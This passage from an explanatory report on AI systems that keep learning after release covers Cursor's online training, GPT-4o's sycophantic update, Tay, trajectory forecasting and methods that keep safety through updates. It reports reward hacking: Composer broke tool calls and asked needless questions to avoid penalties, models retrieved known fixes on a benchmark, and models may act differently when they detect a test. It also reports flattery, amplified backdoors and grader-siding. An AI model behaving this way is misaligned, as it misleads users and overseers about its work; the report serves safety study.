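The researchers then simulated a news service in which seeing a story increased a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers used the service more or less depending on whether it showed them what they liked. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Among less accurate ones, population-based training caused less shift than plain training.

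Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any change it makes. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to normal levels in the two small tests, though cooperation still reached 20% in some settings with few learners. The remedy did not work well in the news simulation.

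The researchers wrote the rule for how the simulated readers' tastes change, so the simulation provides no evidence about how easily real readers change. It does isolate the effect of the training method, since the same simulated readers, following the same rule, changed more under one method than under another. Companies that update products often also choose between versions. If a company compares two recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the better figures, it may favour the one that changed its users more, even if training taught neither to do so.

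### Cursor's retraining from live use

Cursor, the maker of a code editor mentioned earlier, has described its loop in unusual detail. It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the principle with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

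0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

Cursor trained Tab with a method that needs data produced by the current model. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, but after each update the existing records came from the previous model, so Cursor had to release each checkpoint to users to get data for the next step. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the gain came from interrupting programmers less often.

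Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collected billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turned users' responses into rewards, and adjusted all the model's weights. The company then ran its standard tests to check for serious drops in performance and released the new checkpoint if the results were good. The cycle took about five hours.

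In a comparison on live users of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the measures are indirect. For example, an edit may remain only because nobody has noticed the mistake in it.

Both products learned in batches. All users of a given checkpoint had the same fixed weights until Cursor released the next one, so the company could test each version, if only briefly. Live learning also supplemented a much larger amount of training in simulated coding sessions, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano explained that a model must be good before live learning can begin, because people who dislike it will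 not use it and so provide no feedback. In simulation, a model can also try the same task 16 or 128 times so that the results can be compared, whereas a real user gives it one attempt and bears the consequences if that attempt is bad.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer learned two forms of reward hacking during live training, one of which involved invalid tool calls. The model has to issue a tool call in the correct format to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

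Suppose a success scores 1, a failure −1 and a broken call 0. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the model does better by breaking the call. The same is true whenever the chance of success is below one half. Breaking calls also removes hard tasks from the training data, so the model gets less practice at the work it does badly. In this live example, the system improved its score by changing the data it learned from, through a flaw in the record-keeping rather than by changing its users. Cursor fixed the flaw by counting broken calls as failures.

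Composer also learned to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it could safely avoid a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the request. Some questions are useful, which makes this habit harder to recognise than a broken tool call. But the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, however many questions the model asked, and the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through its monitoring and changed the reward.

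### Do real users expose cheating sooner?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to detect. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there are no users to object. Real users object when their code doesn't work, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

Simulated environments imitate a computer better than they imitate the person using it, so they miss some of what annoys people. Cassano also said in the interview that a model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment and try tricks there that it would not use in production. This difference does not arise in live use, because the environment is real.

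Yet monitoring revealed the needless questions, and Cursor's other work shows that it can expose cheating without live users. During Composer 2's simulated training, the company noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes more inventive cases. In one exercise, the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and recovered a missing function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside library. Automated monitoring tools helped the company find both.

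Cursor also built an agent to audit solutions to SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair. It found that 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the code's history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%.

These cases involve different faults, so they cannot show whether users or monitors would catch the same fault first. The company's argument also depends on the reward capturing what users truly want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves. Programmers will probably notice code that does not run, but they are less likely to object to a fault they enjoy or one whose harm appears months later.

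### GPT-4o and the reward for agreement

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down is often a useful sign that something has gone wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, even though each had looked beneficial on its own. The company also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the problem worse, but had no evidence that memory increased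 sycophancy in general.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results, and it released the update.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model's behaviour was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it had kept the earlier model, but restoring the weights could not reverse any decisions users had already made on the chatbot's advice.

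This was batch learning, with updates much less frequent than Cursor's. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch in May 2024, each with its own training and evaluation. A fault still reached the public, so pauses between versions help only if someone uses them to check for the right faults.

The GPT-4o episode is evidence against relying on users to expose bad behaviour. Users' approval helped cause the problem, and their approval in the trial was one reason for the release. User feedback after the full release did help reveal the problem, so a larger and more varied group provided information over several days that the trial had missed. Short-term feedback, such as a rating given seconds after an answer, cannot reflect the later effects of following the advice. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025),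 blamed too much focus on such feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that users' responses can push a model in an unwanted direction, but it does not show that the model then changed what users wanted, which would complete the loop in the news example. The company also says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that its tests had not covered this use well enough. ChatGPT's popularity probably helped create situations for which OpenAI had not prepared it. The company has since promised to treat faults of behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when trials with users look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

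### Tay, an early warning

Users can also steer a learning system deliberately. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental Twitter chatbot that wrote in the style of a young American woman. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Within hours, Tay was repeating users' offensive messages and then producing its own (eWeek, *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users and took Tay offline within a day. Its head of research, Peter Lee, apologised two days after the launch (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

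The website's promise suggests that Tay learned continuously from its conversations, with no separate release at which someone could inspect what it had learned. Some of its offensive messages may not have resulted from learning, since a chatbot can repeat a sentence without storing it. Tay is therefore weaker evidence about continual learning than its reputation suggests, but it shows how quickly hostile users can make a chatbot's conversations differ from those its developer expected.

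## Can anyone forecast how a learning system's behaviour will develop?

Cursor noticed Composer's needless questions only after they had become a trend, and OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery only after releasing the model. A forecast would let a developer act sooner. It would also help because retesting every version of a constantly updating system is too expensive. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators study a learning system's trajectory, meaning how its behaviour changes over many updates, instead of judging single versions.

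### State, update rule and profile

In their formalism, a learning system has an internal state z. The state includes whatever past use can change, such as earlier messages, stored memory and weights. The system receives an input x and picks an output y with a probability that depends on both z and x. An update rule U then combines these with the feedback r from the user or environment to produce the next state:

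new z = U(z, x, y, r)

In a frozen system z never changes, so the odds of each output depend only on the input.

The system's state is poorly suited to direct evaluation because it can contain billions of numbers that mean nothing individually and have no counterpart in other systems. Psychologists face a similar problem and describe people by stable traits rather than by their genes and life history. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise summarise the state in a behavioural profile b, which covers capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). A coding assistant's profile might include its skill with database queries and how often it asks before deleting a file.

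The profile leaves out the system's tools and permissions and the particular facts it has stored, such as a password, though these can matter a great deal. An assistant that is careless with files in 1% of tasks becomes more dangerous when someone gives it access to the live database, even though its profile has not changed.

Before release, evaluators would identify which of these profiles a system can reach and how likely each one is under ordinary use or attack. After release, they would forecast which profile a particular copy is heading toward.

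### Test environments and predictive monitors

Evaluators would do the mapping in sandboxes, test environments that run many copies of a system through many sessions. They could write the inputs in advance, have simulated users react to the system, or let the system choose its own next step. The last two options allow for self-induced shift, because the system's behaviour affects what it encounters next. The evaluators would pause the learning at regular intervals to measure the profile.

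These runs would also supply the training data for a monitor. Each example would contain a system's state at one moment, the interactions that followed and the profile measured afterwards. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 copies of a coding assistant for 50 sessions and test each copy every ten sessions. This would produce 5,000 measured profiles. A monitor could learn from them, for example, that assistants with many notes about quick fixes tend to ask fewer questions ten sessions later. Pacchiardi and colleagues want such monitors to report the confidence of their predictions and to raise an alarm when a trajectory becomes harder to predict.

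The monitor is limited by how closely the sandbox matches real use. Simulated users miss some of what real users do, as Cursor found, and a capable system may recognise a test environment and behave differently there.

This remains a proposal, and no full trial of it seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Some experiments include parts of it. *Continual Learning Exam* puts 17 combinations of model and agent software through the same sequence of tasks while they keep what they have learned. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) follows five agents through nine families of related research tasks and finds that keeping their state helps them reach stronger solutions sooner on average. Both measure how well agents perform rather than what they tend to do. Al-Tawaha and colleagues came closer on safety with their memory experiments. They repeated fixed questions as an agent's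 memory grew and tracked how its responses changed, but did not try to predict the changes.

### Small differences that grow

A monitor trained in a sandbox is useful only if systems with similar states and experiences go on to behave similarly. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that they may not. In chaotic systems such as the weather, tiny differences grow exponentially, so long-range forecasts fail even when scientists know the governing equations.

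Suppose a monitor's estimate of an assistant's state is wrong by 0.001, on a scale where an error of 1 makes the forecast worthless, and the error doubles each session. After n sessions it is

0.001 × 2ⁿ

which passes 1 after ten sessions, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Measuring the state ten times more precisely buys only about three more sessions (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3), and measuring it a thousand times more precisely buys about ten.

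If differences shrink with each update, forecasting gets easier over time. In the news recommender described earlier, differences could shrink or grow, depending on how strongly its predictions affected readers' clicks. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers should prefer update rules that shrink differences, which they call contractive. Such rules may worsen a system's memory. If two assistants with different pasts always become more alike once they share the same experiences, the effects of their earlier experiences must be fading.

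### More than one resting point

Depending on where it starts, a learning system may also settle into one of several stable patterns, which mathematicians call attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that stored memory could produce them, because existing notes influence which notes a system retrieves and what it writes next.

A simplified assistant shows how. Its notes are either cautious or careless. Before writing each new note, it retrieves three old ones at random and copies the attitude of the majority, and the new notes then replace the old. If a share h of the old notes is cautious, the cautious share in the next round is

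3h² − 2h³

| Round | Starting at 60% cautious | Starting at 40% cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 72% | 28% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |

If more than half of an assistant's notes are cautious at the start, it ends up with only cautious notes, and if fewer than half are, it ends up with only careless ones. If the evaluators' simulated users always produce a starting share of cautious notes between 60% and 90%, every test run will end well, however many they do. A customer with an unusual first month could still push an assistant's share below one half, and it would then end up with only careless notes.

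A large random sample of runs puts an upper limit on how often typical use is likely to go wrong, but only for starting points like those in the sample, and an attacker can choose an untypical one. One run that ends badly proves that a bad resting point exists, but no number of good runs can rule one out. Similarly, two diverging runs can show that a system is sensitive to small differences, but ruling out that sensitivity requires a guarantee about every possible state.

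### How strong is the evidence that AI systems behave this way?

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue mostly by analogy. They point out that language models and their memory systems are complicated nonlinear functions, and that training the weights could end in any of many local minima. They call both obstacles plausible but don't measure either in a deployed assistant.

More experimental evidence supports multiple resting points than chaos. In the puzzle world of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the model in each training run learned the rare action everywhere or not at all. Below a certain number of successes, the model kept its old habit, and above it the new behaviour spread to every obstacle and tool at once. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics in a simple mathematical model of reinforcement learning, where the starting point strongly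 affects the result.

The best evidence for sensitivity so far is the pair of look-alike networks that diverge after one lesson, but Bakman and colleagues built their fragile language models on purpose. One large divergence also doesn't show that differences keep doubling. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence for predictability. It reports that most of the reasoning gains from reinforcement learning come from a single direction of change in the weights. Movement along this direction is close to linear, so the researchers could predict where a run would end from an early part of it. This is encouraging for ordinary training runs, but it is weaker evidence about an assistant whose users respond to each change, or about habits that a reasoning test does not measure.

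Researchers could directly test how sensitive a learning system is to small changes in its history. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) defines a suitable comparison for agents that revise their own software and memory. Researchers would replace one task in an agent's history with another from the same source, rerun every later update with the same random choices, and compare the resulting agent with the original. Repeating this with increasingly long histories would show whether the difference between the two agents grows or fades.

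### Forecasting a sudden switch within one session

Abrupt change can still be predictable. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave language models a growing series of example answers written in the voice of a character, such as a narcissist or a psychopath. With few examples, the models mostly kept to their usual answers. As examples accumulated, the models' answers changed slowly, then rapidly, then levelled off. The researchers also used activation steering, which pushes a model towards a trait by adding a fixed direction to its internal activity.

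Their formula treats each example as evidence for the persona. Let N be the number of examples and m the strength of steering. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of an in-character answer divided by the chance of the opposite answer:

log odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the model's initial leaning, a is the effect of steering, γ sets how strongly the examples count, and α sets how quickly the weight of additional examples declines. The researchers fitted all four parameters to the model's average answers. Setting b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with no steering, shows the shape of the curve.

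| Examples so far | Log odds | Chance of an in-character answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4 | 2% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |

According to the formula, the behaviour switches after 36 examples, so a tester who stopped after four would see almost no sign of it. Steering that added 1 to the log odds would lower that number to 25.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data, and the predicted and actual switch points had a correlation of 0.97. The held-out data came from other steering strengths, not from longer conversations, so the result doesn't show that behaviour after 100 examples can be predicted from the first 20. The setting was also simple, with yes-or-no questions and examples that all pushed the same way. The formula fitted averages better than individual responses,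 and steering had no clear effect on some other models. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite this work as an early example of a predictive monitor, which is fair for learning within one session, but predicting the effect of months of contradictory notes would be much harder.

### Forecasting from the training data

When learning changes a model's weights, a developer would like to know what a batch of data will do before training on it. Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors offers a way to estimate this for personality traits. The researchers compare the model's internal activity when its answers show a trait, such as sycophancy, with its activity when they do not. The difference is a direction that Qureshi, summarising an interview with co-author Owain Evans, describes as "something like an internal dial".

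To make a forecast, the developer runs the new training examples through the unchanged model and measures how far they lie along this direction, compared with the model's own answers to the same prompts. Examples that lie further along it will probably strengthen the trait. The team found that these estimates correlated strongly with how the trait changed after fine-tuning.

The method works only for traits that someone has already defined. OpenAI could have used it to measure sycophancy before an update, but is unlikely to have prepared a vector for goblins. As Qureshi notes, adjusting a vector lets researchers influence a behaviour without explaining everything the model associates with it. The method also requires the training data in advance. A company that trains in batches, as Cursor does, could check each batch before training. A system that updates after every conversation has no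 batch to check, so predicting its behaviour next month would require predicting the conversations it will have by then.

Reading the training data is a less reliable way to forecast its effects. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. Removing training examples that showed a trait often failed to remove the trait. For date confusion and blackmail, they found small sets of prompts where deleting the prompts did not remove the behaviour, but having a different model write the answers did. Much of the effect therefore came from which model had written the answers, and the researchers still do not know which features of the text caused it.

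### Which traits spread during reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training examples, so a forecast has to estimate which of its behaviours will earn reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study traits that spread even though the reward does not target them. Let s be 1 for an answer that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't. Let ω be the number of times likelier that answer becomes after an update. The change in the trait's share of answers is then

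change = Cov(ω, s)

the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait gain probability on average. Evolutionary biologists use the same relation, called the Price equation, to describe how selection changes a population.

For example, suppose 20% of answers agree with a user's mistaken hint. If an update makes such answers 1.2 times as likely and all others 0.95 times as likely, the share rises to 0.2 × 1.2, or 24%, and the covariance is 0.04.

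Soubki and colleagues tested this on a model with half a billion weights that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The model earned a reward only when it answered correctly. Across 100 updates, the running total of the covariances closely matched the measured change in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model.

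This explains a change more than it forecasts one, because calculating ω requires the updated model. But it indicates that a real forecast would require knowing how common a trait is before training and how much extra reward it brings.

A trait that is too rare to detect before training can become common during it. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) planted a habit of consulting an attacker-controlled outside tool in two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of cases. The tool always gave correct answers, so using it earned more reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training and to between 13% and 30% on other test inputs.

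If the odds of a habit double with each round of training, a habit that starts in 0.1% of answers will appear in just over half of them after ten rounds. A developer who knew the rate of growth could easily forecast this, but a test of 100 answers before training would probably not show the habit.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

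Training in more varied environments can favour strategies that work everywhere over tricks that work in only one. If 1,000 rounds of training cover ten environments equally, a trick that works in only one gets at most 100 rounds of reinforcement. With 100 environments it gets at most ten, while a strategy that works everywhere can get 1,000 in either case. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

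Van der Weij and colleagues report that they verified the framework across several training pipelines and models. Højmark and colleagues found that later checkpoints of o3 sided more with the grader, which fits the prediction about reward-seeking. This is weak support, because they followed one training run and did not vary its diversity. Applying the framework to a product that learns from its users would also require estimating how those users will react. Even so, Apollo Research now puts this kind of research ahead of testing current models because, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026*, such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do."

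### Would output filters be enough?

Blocking harmful outputs as they occur may not remove the need for forecasts, though some critics would say it does. Pacchiardi and colleagues support keeping filters, for instance to stop toxic language. But developers adjust filters to the version they release, and a system that has changed since then may misbehave in ways the filter misses or detects only after the damage is done.

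The simulated customer-service agent learned to give refunds to get high ratings. A filter could miss this because each refund could look reasonable on its own. The fault lay in how often the agent gave them. Catching the problem would not necessarily require a forecast. Counting refunds each week would probably have revealed it, much as Cursor's monitoring revealed Composer's reluctance to edit. Pacchiardi and colleagues also recommend tracking broad indicators of this kind alongside their own method.

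Another objection is that evaluators could test the system after every learning step, as in older research on online learning. This works when the tasks are few and well defined, but it is impractical for a general-purpose assistant that learns separately for each of a million users. A further objection is that developers already fine-tune and attack their models before release to find out how much their behaviour can be changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that these tests leave out what a deployed copy has experienced since release, which is the information a forecast would use. They also address the objection that users can already build agents nobody has tested, replying that many of those agents keep memories too and so need the same kind of evaluation.

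The hardest objection to answer is that every general-purpose learning system may be chaotic and have several resting points. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this possibility and say that only experiments can settle the question. Short-term forecasts might still be useful, as they are for the weather. In the doubling example, an initial error of 0.001 grows to only 0.008 after three sessions. A developer could measure the system again every few sessions and pause its learning whenever the monitor's confidence dropped.

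## Can updates be limited so that what was verified stays true?

Developers can limit a system's learning even when they cannot predict where it will lead, but the available methods give very different levels of protection. Penalising change makes an update less likely to damage old behaviour. With some newer methods, developers can prove that a stated property will survive every permitted update. Shields and backup controllers let the system learn freely and block dangerous actions.

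### Penalties on changing important weights

The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced. It acts like a set of springs, each pulling one weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that mattered more to the old task. While the network learns a new task, training minimises

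L = L_new + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value after the old task, so the bracket measures how far the weight has moved. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much changing that weight would change the network's predictions on the old task. The sum Σ runs over all the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

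To estimate Fᵢ, the developer runs examples of the old task through the network and averages the squared slope of the log-probability with respect to each weight. This takes little data. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 examples were enough for its networks, which classified small photographs.

EWC guarantees nothing, because a strong enough pull from the new task can stretch any spring. Suppose a network has one weight with an old value of 1 and a spring of stiffness λF = 4. The new task's error is ½a(θ − 3)², so it pulls the weight towards 3 with strength a. Training then ends at

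θ = (3a + 4) / (a + 4)

The weight stops at 1.4 if a is 1 and at 2.6 if a is 16. If the old behaviour breaks down when the weight is above 2, only the second update damages it. A larger λ would keep the weight below 2 in that case, but the weight still passes 2 whenever a is greater than λF, and the developer does not know in advance how large a will be for future tasks.

The importance scores are also rough. They treat each weight separately, although weights interact, and they measure only how much each weight mattered on the old examples. If none of those examples involved deleting files, EWC may not protect the weights that make the model ask before deleting them. A review, *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), adds that the original derivation covered only two tasks and that other researchers have questioned using the penalty for longer sequences of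 tasks.

### Keeping refusals through fine-tuning

The same methods can protect safety training if the developer treats refusing harmful requests as the old task. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested this for a service where customers upload data to fine-tune a model. They trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sounded harmful. Then they fine-tuned it on mathematics, film reviews or programming. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, averaged over three test sets, and the model's score on a programming test after fine-tuning on programming.

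| Method | Unsafe after mathematics | Unsafe after film reviews | Unsafe after programming | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 18.9 |

Using EWC meant giving up more than half of the programming skill, and the model was still unsafe after training on mathematics. Learning without Forgetting worked better. It trains the updated model to match the old model's internal activity on the customer's own data, so it needs no stored safety examples. Dark Experience Replay did best on safety. It stores some harmful requests with the old model's raw scores for possible next words, and penalises the updated model for departing from those scores. For the mathematics task, 250 stored examples were enough.

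Alssum and colleagues then mixed harmful examples into the customer's mathematics data. When these made up 10% of the data, the two better methods performed similarly, with unsafe answers to 2.7% of requests under Learning without Forgetting and 2.3% under Dark Experience Replay. At 20%, the rates rose to 55.6% and 3.5% respectively. A developer who had tested both methods only at 10% would have had no warning of this difference.

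Replay also made the model refuse more harmless requests. With 10% harmful data, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 3.0% under Learning without Forgetting and 1.3% after plain fine-tuning. Each experiment used only one round of customer data, whereas a system that learns in use would go through many.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, followed models through four rounds of training, on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Their method keeps no safety data and instead controls which new examples the model learns from. For each example, they calculate the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the example would change the weights. They discard examples with unusually high or low error, then train on the 20% of the batch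 whose gradient sizes are closest to the median.

Examples with large gradients caused most of the damage. Many of them had harmless content but required a very short answer where the model would normally write a long one. Bach and colleagues suspect that such examples move the model back towards its state before safety training, but their measurements of the direction of change support this only weakly.

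The next table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four rounds.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Filtered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 17.4 | 10.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 40.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 14.1 | 6.0 |

On HarmBench, a more varied set of attacks, filtering cut LLaMA's rate from 27.8% to 5.0%, while EWC raised it slightly to 31.0%. Capping the size of every gradient helped little, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the steps. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still but reduced performance on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The filter adds about 51% to the computation.

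These are large improvements, but nearly one in five harmful requests still succeeded against LLaMA. Bach and colleagues also cite evidence that the weights of a safety-trained model lie in a region with a sharp boundary, and that refusals collapse once an update crosses it. Average results over past updates therefore give limited reassurance about the next one.

### Proving that permitted updates are safe

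A guarantee has to cover every update the system might make, including updates from data nobody has seen yet. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) find a whole region of weights in which the property holds, then keep all later learning inside it, so they don't need a new proof for each set of weights. The region is a box, so each weight has its own lowest and highest permitted value.

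For example, in the two-weight networks described earlier, the safety rule that an input of 5 must never produce an output above 6 holds as long as w₁ · w₂ is at most 1.2. In network A, where both weights are 1, both can rise to about 1.095, because 1.095 × 1.095 ≈ 1.2. In network B, w₁ can rise from 10 to 10.95 while w₂ rises from 0.1 to 0.1095.

The lesson that made network B unsafe moved w₂ to 0.2, outside the box. If the training software moves w₂ back to 0.1095, the output for an input of 5 becomes 5.48 instead of 10.00. The slope is then 1.096, close to the 1.1 that the lesson was meant to teach. Network A's weights moved only to 1.01, so they need no correction.

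In a real network, the software has to search for the limits because no formula gives them directly. It starts with a range for every weight and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit could take. This gives a guaranteed worst case for all weights within those ranges, and takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally. The software then widens the ranges for as long as the worst case remains acceptable.

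*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to agents that learn by trial and error. The developer supplies a function that labels an action as unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading directly to harm. A state is safety-critical if at least one action there is unsafe. The agent is safe if its highest-rated action is safe in every safety-critical state.

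Requiring the agent's most highly rated action to be safe is awkward to optimise, because the top choice can switch abruptly from one action to another. Anisimov and colleagues therefore use the total probability that the agent gives to safe actions. If M is the largest number of safe actions in any critical state, they require this total to exceed M/(1 + M) everywhere in the box. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 3/4. The best safe action must then have a probability above 1/4 and the unsafe one a probability below 1/4, so the top choice is safe. The test also rejects some agents that would choose safely, such as one that gives 25% to its only safe action and 18.75% to each of four unsafe ones.

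If αᵢ is how far weight i may move in either direction, the software solves

maximise log α₁ + log α₂ + … while the lowest safe probability in the box stays above M/(1 + M)

The sum of logarithms is largest when the box has the greatest volume. The agent then trains on the new task with ordinary reinforcement learning, and after every step the software clips any weight that has left its range back into it. Every version of the agent during this training is safe on the original task, so its safety there doesn't have to be proved again after each update.

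The researchers tried it in two small grid worlds, with ten training runs in each. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a four-by-four grid without falling through holes in the ice, and the holes move for the second task. The table below shows how each agent did on the first map after mastering the second.

| Method | Critical states handled safely | Trips without a fall | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
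| Unrestricted learning | 88% | 10% | 0.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

A small shortfall in the first column could produce a very large one in the second, because one bad choice on the usual route ends almost every trip. In the other world, Poisoned Apple, the unrestricted and EWC agents handled 93% of critical states safely, compared with 100% for SafeAdapt. But the proof covered only the agent's safety, not its skill at collecting apples, and SafeAdapt's reward on the first map fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as for unrestricted learning. In larger Frozen Lake grids, up to eight by eight, SafeAdapt stayed completely safe on the old map and did slightly worse than the others on the new one.

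The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- There is a finite list of states and actions, so the software can check every critical state.
- Each critical state has at least one safe action.
- The original agent already passes the probability test.
- In use, the agent always takes its top-rated action and never picks at random.

The guarantee also covers only the original task. The agent can still fall into a hole on the second map, where it learns only from ordinary rewards.

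A language-model assistant meets almost none of these conditions. It has no finite list of situations, it usually picks its words partly at random, and nobody can label every harmful sentence in advance. Depth is also an obstacle, because the calculated ranges get looser with each layer, so in a deep network the box may leave the early layers almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues applied their version to photographs, hate-speech detection and reviews in several languages, but in the photograph tests they updated only the final layer after the first task. They also found that the largest box was not the most useful, because the search kept widening the ranges of weights that hardly affected the output.

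Where nobody can list every case, their guarantee becomes statistical. If the property is accuracy, measured on N examples, then for 95% confidence the measured worst case must beat the requirement by

√(ln 20 / 2N)

This margin is about 12 percentage points with 100 examples and about 1.2 with 10,000. The guarantee requires the examples to come from the same mix of situations as real use, so it can fail under distribution shift even when every weight stays within its allowed range.

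### Shields and backup controllers

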